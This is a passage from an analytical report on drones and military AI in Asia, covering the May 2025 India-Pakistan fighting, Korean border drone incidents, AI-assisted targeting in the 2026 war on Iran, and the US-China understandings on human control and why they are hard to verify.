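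AI had a more public role in propaganda. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), based on interviews with 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from the two countries, describes fabricated videos and audio clips in which Indian officials apologised to Pakistan and Pakistani leaders conceded defeat. Interviewees on both sides said the volume of contradictory reports made it hard to know which to believe.

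Indians and Pakistanis disagreed about who had attacked on the night of 7 May, and officials often used "drone" and "missile" loosely, although a ballistic missile is much more alarming than a drone. This basic uncertainty mattered more than uncertainty about how autonomous the drones were, and there is no sign that the latter worried either government.

### Whether the drones limited the fighting

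The main evidence that drones replaced more dangerous attacks is India's aircraft losses on the first day. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, argues that India did not attack Pakistan's air defences at first, in order to show restraint, and that this exposed its aircraft. India then attacked those defences largely with drones, which put no pilots at risk. Ali (2025), who takes Pakistan's side, also thinks India turned to drones to avoid losing more aircraft.

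Neither military reacted to the nightly drones with extreme alarm. Brookings places them in a "murky middle ground" between artillery fire, which is common in Kashmir, and ballistic missiles, which might be a prelude to nuclear use. India described its first response as "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames showed similar restraint when they lost drones.

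Pakistan's military denied sending any drones, so the Pakistani public saw India's reply on 8 May as a new attack. Even Pakistanis who believed India's account might have thought that attacking Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities, was an excessive response to raids on smaller Indian cities. *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities* (Basrur, 2025) warns that drones allow precise attacks that a government can deny, but increase the risk of miscalculation. The denial may have protected Pakistan from blame abroad, but it also made India's reply harder to justify to Pakistanis.

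The drones also helped bring about the heaviest strikes of the conflict. India's director-general of air operations said that after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones, India's leaders decided to strike "where it would hurt". Early on 10 May, India hit air bases across Pakistan with cruise missiles and other weapons. One base, Nur Khan, is just over a kilometre from the offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations. That morning, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but about three hours later the defence minister said none had been scheduled.

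India's earlier drone attacks may have made these strikes easier by damaging radars or leading crews to switch them off. Brookings notes that an attack on air defences can look like preparation for a larger attack. A larger attack did follow in this case, so Pakistani officers have reason to assume that one will follow next time.

Any account of what would have happened without drones is speculative. Pakistan might have stopped after its success in the air on 7 May, which the Stimson Center thinks could have ended the crisis, or it might have fired ballistic missiles two nights sooner. The drones probably delayed heavier strikes and then gave India a reason to launch them. The second effect is better supported because an Indian commander described it, though he also had an interest in presenting India's largest attack as a response.

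The two armies agreed to a ceasefire over a military hotline on the afternoon of 10 May, after American officials had pressed both governments to stop. McClafferty concludes that both sides had escalated mostly by choice, and one interviewee said that the next confrontation "will not start from zero". McClafferty also concludes that the risk of an accident was serious. In 2022 India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake, in peacetime, and Pakistan did not retaliate. Officers who saw a similar launch in May 2025 might have taken it for an attack.

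Small Wars Journal's *How is India Integrating Drones in its War-Fighting?* (2026) reports that India's plans to integrate drones by 2030 gained momentum after its four days of combat with Pakistan, and that both countries increased their military purchases. This supports the response claim. It counts slightly against the uncertainty claim, because India sped up its plans even though the combat had taught each side a good deal about the other's drones. However, the two governments disagree about what happened, and neither learned how good its rival's next drones will be.

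### The Korean border

In December 2022, five North Korean drones crossed the border, and one reached the edge of the no-fly zone around the presidential office in Seoul. South Korea responded by flying its own drones into the North. The United Nations Command, which oversees the armistice, found that both Koreas had violated it.

In October 2024, North Korea accused South Korea of using drones to drop leaflets over Pyongyang and ordered artillery units near the border to prepare to fire, though they did not fire. South Korean prosecutors later charged the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, with ordering drone flights to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. If the prosecutors are right, the greatest danger came from a leader who wanted a confrontation and could use drones to provoke one without risking a pilot.

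North Korea made a similar accusation in January 2026. According to *How the UN Command can help avert conflict with North Korea* (Bosack, 2026), the episode could have grown into a broader confrontation, but President Lee Jae Myung's government quickly opened an investigation and promised to prevent a repeat.

South Korea nearly intercepted an American drone six months later. On 29 July 2026, American forces texted an official in a South Korean army corps about a planned drone flight. The official assumed that the drone would fly low, replied that there was no restriction and did not tell any superiors. Xinhua's *S. Korea-U.S. communication error leads to near-interception of U.S. drone* (2026) reports that when the drone flew higher than expected the next day, South Korean forces failed to recognise it and prepared to intercept it. The Korea Times' *U.S. military drone flies over inter-Korean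 border area, prompts civilian evacuation* (2026) reports that residents near the border left their homes as a precaution.

The rules required the Americans to submit a formal document for approval by a higher command. The South Koreans needed to know whose drone it was, so better software on the drone would not have helped. The same confusion about a North Korean drone would be more dangerous, because the two Koreas have no joint exercise staff who can phone each other.

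In November 2026 South Korea replaced its drone command with a new Defense Drone Agency. *Seoul launches new drone development agency to counter North Korean advances* (Park, 2026) notes that this came days after Kim Jong Un attended a drone exhibition. The change was probably a response to the North's drones in general, but it is unlikely to have been a response to the exhibition, because a government can't design an agency in a few days. Prosecutors had also implicated the old command in the drone flights over Pyongyang, which gave the government a domestic reason to replace it.

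### Near Taiwan and Japan, and at sea

In August 2022 Chinese civilian drones repeatedly flew over Taiwanese garrisons on Kinmen, a group of islands a few kilometres from the Chinese coast. One filmed soldiers throwing stones at it. Taiwan then announced rules of engagement under which soldiers would fire warning flares, report the drone, try to drive it off and finally shoot it down. On 1 September they shot one down for the first time, and China did not respond with force. Taiwan's largest drone orders came three years later, after much heavier use of drones in Ukraine, so the Kinmen flights probably did little to prompt them.

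Japan sends fighter jets to watch Chinese military drones that pass near its southwestern islands. In 2013, after a Chinese drone flew near the Senkakus, Japanese officials considered shooting down drones that ignored warnings, and China's defence ministry said it would treat a shootdown as an act of war. In 2023, Japan loosened its rules so that its forces could fire on an uncrewed aircraft that entered Japanese airspace and endangered air traffic or people on the ground. The encounters have typically ended with the drone flying on, but they put only Japan's pilots at risk because the Chinese aircraft have no crew.

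Navies have also captured each other's uncrewed vessels. In December 2016, a Chinese ship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea while the American crew that launched it was nearby. The United States protested, and China returned the glider five days later. In 2022, Iranian forces twice seized small American sailing drones in Middle Eastern waters and released them after American ships arrived. Nobody fired in any of these cases. Seizing an uncrewed vessel can make a political point and also let the captor examine a rival's technology.

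In these incidents, governments argued about who owned the vehicle, where it was and what it was doing there, rather than how autonomous it was. None of the incidents led to war, but that is only limited reassurance. If each of ten such incidents had a 7% chance of starting a war, there would still be about a 50% chance that none did. How a government responds to a quadcopter over a garrison is also a poor guide to how it would respond to a drone that disabled a warning radar during a crisis.

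### AI-assisted targeting in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Newsweek reported that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Ved Shinde writes in *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, a Lowy Institute commentary, that Maven speeds up targeting decisions tenfold "without sacrificing analytical judgement".

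People could still check 1,000 targets a day with enough analysts. If each target takes one analyst half an hour, the work takes 500 hours, which 21 analysts on duty at all times could finish in a day. But more targets also mean more mistakes unless accuracy improves. If 1% of targets are wrong, an army that strikes 100 a day makes one mistake a day, and an army that strikes 1,000 makes ten. The faster army would have to cut its error rate to 0.1% to make as few mistakes as the slower one.

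The best-known mistake of the war was a strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, that killed more than 120 children on the war's first day. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of September 2026, the American military had not officially acknowledged responsibility and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

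AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school is still an allegation. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the inquiry, reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, and that outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg report, but its headline goes further than the report does. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision, though he took no part in it.

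Even if all of Bloomberg's reporting is right, it doesn't establish how much difference AI made. An analyst working slowly from the same old images might also have approved the strike, or might have used the extra time to look for newer ones. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw the Minab strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

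*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Harm rose after the US began using AI, though this alone can't show that the software caused the increase.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence. AI verification could catch many errors, but probably not if it relies on the same old photograph of a building as the targeting program.

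There is little public evidence of what Asian armed forces concluded from the Iran war. Yuan credits recent wars with strengthening Chinese analysts' belief in military AI, but these include Ukraine, so it is unclear how much Iran contributed. Pakistan's defence secretary could have been thinking of Iran when he gave his warning to the Xiangshan Forum, or of his own country's four days of fighting with India.

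The figure of 1,000 targets a day shows that American forces can process a long list of targets quickly, which should worry any commander whose airfields and headquarters are on such a list. It is much weaker evidence that they could find a missile launcher that has left its base. Chinese planners could easily infer the second ability from the first. If they did, their government might scatter its nuclear launchers early in a crisis for fear of an ability the United States has not demonstrated.

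## Agreements, dialogue and verification

Governments could prevent some misjudgements of this kind by telling each other what their systems can do, or by promising not to use them in certain ways. The United States and China have begun to do a little of both, but their agreements are short and neither side can check that the other is keeping them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A Chinese press release that August, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, pointed to a second round, but the talks lapsed when the US administration changed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject.

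In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China.

The Lima promise covers only the final decision to launch, so a president who ordered a launch because faulty software reported an attack would not have broken it. It also required little of the United States, which had made a similar promise in 2022. It may have been a bigger step for China, since Beijing took six months to match the American promise after a US official publicly urged China and Russia to do so in May 2024.

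Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject at their Beijing summit in May 2026, where they agreed to hold government talks on AI. A Chinese spokesman confirmed the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The table compares what each side has said about the three meetings that produced more than an agreement to talk.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
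|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

Press descriptions of the Washington agreement vary more than the official texts do. Some reports compared the new channel to a Cold War hotline, and others called it an alert system. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical sentences from both governments, apart from "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments said only that the two countries agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents.

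A few days earlier, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026) in *Bessent*. A duty to notify would be more demanding than a channel, which allows a government to call but does not require it to. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese military network, nothing in the published texts would oblige Washington to admit it.

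Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries also agreed at the Washington summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This may matter more in a crisis over Taiwan, because officers could use such a link to ask about a drone or a lost satellite whether or not anyone suspected AI was involved.

The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November 2026 goes furthest, but the account of its terms comes from one side. Bessent described it on television the next day, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that, under the presidents' agreement, people should have a part in every military decision made by "SI", short for super intelligence, and added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides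 agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Each version would allow different weapons. The first would seem to require a person's involvement when a drone picks its own target. The last would let a general order an attack on a fleet and leave every later choice to 1,000 drones. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", so even an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it could count as involved.

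In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. He had used similar language in September, saying AI development should always be under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions or the incident channel, so it is compatible with Bessent's but doesn't confirm it. Official summaries often leave things out, and Beijing may have accepted the point in private, but an American commander could not hold a Chinese counterpart to wording that China has not published.

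Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December and have agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In that phrase, strategic stability refers to the whole relationship, including trade, not to whether either side feels pressure to strike first.

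### Which Asian states have joined wider agreements

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it promise to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024.

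In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". The UN General Assembly voted in December 2023 to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons.

| State | Political Declaration | Seoul blueprint | UN vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
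| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | For |
| Japan | Endorsed | Endorsed | For |
| South Korea | Endorsed | Endorsed | For |
| Pakistan | Not endorsed | Endorsed | For |
| China | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Abstained |
| India | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Against |
| North Korea | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Abstained |

Of these states, only American allies have joined the United States in all three. This pattern is hard to interpret because a government may reject a text as much for its sponsor as for its contents. China, for instance, endorsed the first REAIM text in 2023 but declined the Seoul blueprint in September 2024.

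China may also have objected to the Seoul text's call for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include early warning and the analysis that reaches a leader. The Lima promise, which China accepted two months later, did not mention "informing".

American support has since weakened. At the third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, about 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text. South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not, which suggests that China is not the only country blocking progress.

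India and Pakistan disagree about whether there should be a treaty on autonomous weapons. Pakistan wants binding limits, while India considers a treaty premature and prefers to keep the discussion in the Geneva forum on conventional weapons, where decisions require consensus. These positions may reflect the countries' interests as much as their principles, since India has more engineers and money, and limits on new technology would keep it from gaining a larger lead over Pakistan.

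China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a 2022 paper, it defined the weapons it considers unacceptable by five features, including that no person can stop them once they start and that they can learn beyond what their makers expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could accept a ban based on this definition without giving up any of the drones it has shown in parades.

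In December 2024, the General Assembly passed its broader resolution on military AI by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution got this much support partly because it asked governments for their views without setting any limits.

### Why outsiders cannot check the software

Suppose two countries each promise to keep a person in charge of 1,000 attack drones, and one secretly lets 50 of its drones attack without human approval. If this required a visible change to the hardware, inspectors who examined 60 of that country's drones at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50. But the change can be made in software, so random sampling could miss it entirely if the country installed the forbidden version after the inspection.

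Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of it. On a later visit, they could check whether the fingerprint still matched. A match would prove that they were looking at the approved program, but the owner could still have hidden a second copy, since software is easy to copy.

Testing is no easier. A foreign inspector would have to watch a drone under jamming to find out how it behaves when it loses contact with its operator. The inspector would also learn which frequencies it uses and which disguises fool it. More realistic tests would be more useful to an enemy, so even a military that was complying with the agreement would have good reason to refuse them.

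A promise to keep weapons under human control is harder to verify than most because a drone that needs permission to fire can look and fly just like one that doesn't. Logs of each approval could help after an attack, but the drone's owner keeps them. Inspectors could also learn little from them about the quality of each decision. An officer who approves 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds on average for each, but the log would still record every approval as a human decision.

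These objections are much weaker against rules about a machine's observable behavior than against agreements about what happens inside it.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships often sailed dangerously close to one another, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, promising to keep clear of each other's formations, stop aiming guns and missile launchers at each other's ships, and signal their intentions. They also agreed to meet every year to go through complaints. By American officials' count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the early 1980s.

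Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. States would agree in advance how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet each other or a crewed vessel. For example, an uncrewed boat might have to stay 500 metres from a foreign warship, broadcast that it has no crew and turn away on receiving an agreed signal. The other side could use radar and radio to check that the boat complies, without needing to know whether a neural network, a conventional autopilot or a remote operator is controlling it.

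Such rules could make small incidents less alarming. If a boat came within 50 metres, both navies would know that something had gone wrong and have an agreed way to ask what had happened. An incidents agreement is best suited to disputes over a vehicle's position or owner, such as the 2016 glider seizure and the July 2026 confusion near the Korean border.

An opponent could also exploit a published rule. If Chinese captains knew that every American drone boat turned away at 500 metres, they could force the boats wherever they liked by approaching them. Navies might therefore keep the exact distance vague or let the boat hold its course after a warning, but either choice would make violations harder to prove. The rules would also apply only in peacetime, since no one would expect a drone attacking an invasion fleet to keep its distance.

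Notifying a rival of accidents is a simpler idea, and India and Pakistan have already tried it. They agreed in 2005 to give notice of ballistic missile tests and in 2007 to tell each other at once about accidents with nuclear weapons. When India launched a BrahMos by mistake in March 2022, neither agreement applied, because the BrahMos is a cruise missile and this one had no nuclear warhead. India publicly admitted the mistake two days later, after Pakistan had announced the intrusion. An agreement limited to "AI incidents" could fail in the same way, because nobody may know in the first hours whether software was to blame. A duty to report any unintended launch or border crossing, whatever the cause, would avoid this problem.

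### Shared tests and trusted hardware

Bessent hopes the new dialogue will also cover how each country tests advanced AI models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for such testing and for keeping human judgement in command.

Two armies can share a method of testing without sharing their results. American engineers could explain how they measure whether a target-recognition program is overconfident, and Chinese engineers could apply the method to their own program in private. Each side would then have some reason to think the other's systems were less likely to fail by accident. But better tests can also lead a cautious rival to field its weapons sooner, as in Stafford and colleagues' model.

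Brookings recommends beginning with exchanges of this kind, on a short list of technical risks, and leaving red lines until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. The Center for International Security and Strategy, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, would take up red lines earlier, at least for nuclear command. It considers a complete ban on AI there unrealistic and wants the two sides to identify limits that both could accept, with retired officers and scholars helping to prepare for the talks. Taking up red lines early has a practical advantage, because the Lima promise already exists and negotiators could extend it to warning systems. But a red line on warning systems would be among the hardest to verify, which is the reason for building trust first.

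Hardware could reduce how much countries have to rely on trust. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that advanced chips save occasional snapshots of the models they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the owner's declared record of the training. To hide a large forbidden project, a country would have to keep thousands of chips out of the sample.

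The scheme suits projects that need a huge data centre. Software that recognises ships from a drone may need only a few dozen chips to train and one small chip to run, so the scheme would miss it. Checking how a country trains a large model also doesn't show what its army later uses the model for.

Engineers could fit individual weapons with a physical lock that prevents firing until an operator sends a code, like the locks on American nuclear weapons. If both countries helped to design the lock and sealed it against tampering, each might trust the locks on the other's weapons. But jamming would block the code, and resisting jamming is the main reason Taiwan might want autonomy. A rule requiring such locks on every drone in the strait would therefore benefit China more than Taiwan. Countries would most readily accept verifiable human control over weapons that they expect to stay in contact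 with, such as nuclear forces, or that do not need to fire immediately.

### Whether promises that cost nothing are worth having

Sceptics have a good case against the statements made so far. None is legally binding or required a government to cancel a weapon, and both presidents at Lima promised to keep a power that leaders rarely want to give away. Competition has also continued. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries' emphasis on winning made aggressive joint action very difficult.

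The main reply is that statements can still carry information even when they are easy to make, as they do in Baliga and Sjöström's model. But some state must be willing to give the unfriendly answer, and when nearly every state signs, observers learn little about any of them from the signatures.

Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be cautious or aggressive. Every cautious state would sign a vague promise of human control, and so would 90% of aggressive ones. After the rival signs, the chance that it is cautious rises only from 50% to 53%. Now add terms that hurt, such as inspections of a few bases, so that only 30% of aggressive states would sign. A signature then raises the chance to 77%. (This assumes that cautious states still sign, though some would refuse in order to protect their secrets.)

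By this reasoning, refusals have been the most informative acts. China's six months of silence after the American appeal of May 2024 suggested that its agreement was not automatic. The American and Chinese refusals in Spain suggest that both governments see drawbacks even in voluntary principles. The motives for refusing are less certain. An aggressive state might have voted against the 2024 resolution, as North Korea did, but so might a weak state that expects any new rule to be used against it.

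Statements can also influence decisions within a government, whether or not they help it tell its rivals apart. An American or Chinese officer who objects to automating part of the nuclear force can now quote their own president. It is reasonable to hope that this happens, but outsiders cannot see how often it does, and there is no public evidence of it.

### Whether openness would calm rivals

Before the Washington summit, Bessent told reporters that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest caution, because rivals who discover that they are nearly level may take more risks. The effect of transparency also depends on what each government discloses.

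In September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean in more than 40 years. It told the United States beforehand, which made it much less likely that anyone would mistake the launch for an attack, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. Japan complained that the Chinese military had not told it in advance. The notice was reassuring about that launch, but the test also showed Washington that the missile worked.

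Governments can often disclose how their military AI systems will behave without disclosing how capable they are. A navy can announce where its drone boats will be next week, how to contact their operators and what the boats will do if someone approaches, without revealing how well they find submarines. It can also admit that a drone crossed a border because of a fault. This openness deals with mistakes and gives a close rival little reason to speed up its own program.

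Demonstrating capability is riskier. If the United States proved to Chinese officials that it could not track their mobile launchers, China would have less reason to scatter them early in a crisis. But the United States could prove this only by showing China its best tracking system, and China would use what it learned to hide its launchers better. If the system performed too well, the demonstration would confirm China's fear that its launchers can be tracked. The states that would gain most from reassuring a rival about counterforce are therefore the least able to do so by opening their systems to inspection.

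### What the record shows about behaviour

Agreements on conduct have changed behaviour in Asia when both governments wanted them to. The United States and China adopted rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the decade before. After Biden and Xi met in California that November, the Pentagon reported a marked fall. The written rules did not change, so the change in political relations probably explains most of the fall.

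A hotline helps only if both sides are willing to use it. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Indian and Pakistani commanders, however, used their hotline to agree to the ceasefire of May 2025.

In 2018, North and South Korea banned uncrewed aircraft within 10 to 15 kilometres of their land border as part of a wider agreement. Radar could in principle detect violations without anyone inspecting software. North Korea broke the ban with its drone flights in December 2022. South Korea suspended part of the agreement in November 2023 after the North launched a spy satellite, and the North then abandoned it. The South suspended the rest in June 2024. Both sides could see violations and so knew the agreement was failing, but this did not save it.

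India and Pakistan have a better record with a more modest agreement. Every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the nuclear sites that each has agreed not to attack. They did so again in January 2026, less than eight months after bombing each other's air bases. The lists are easy to produce, though neither side can be sure that the other's is complete. The exchange has survived because the agreement forbids only attacks that neither government wants to make in a non-nuclear war.

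There is nothing comparable yet for the statements on AI. No public evidence connects the Lima promise to a change in any American or Chinese nuclear system, and both countries may have intended to keep people in charge anyway. The Shenzhen understanding is little more than two weeks old. If the two governments want it to affect weapons, their armed forces will have to write down which operations count as major and what the person involved must do. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without requiring a person to approve each target, and an army with that policy could satisfy Bessent's loosest version of the understanding without changing the policy.
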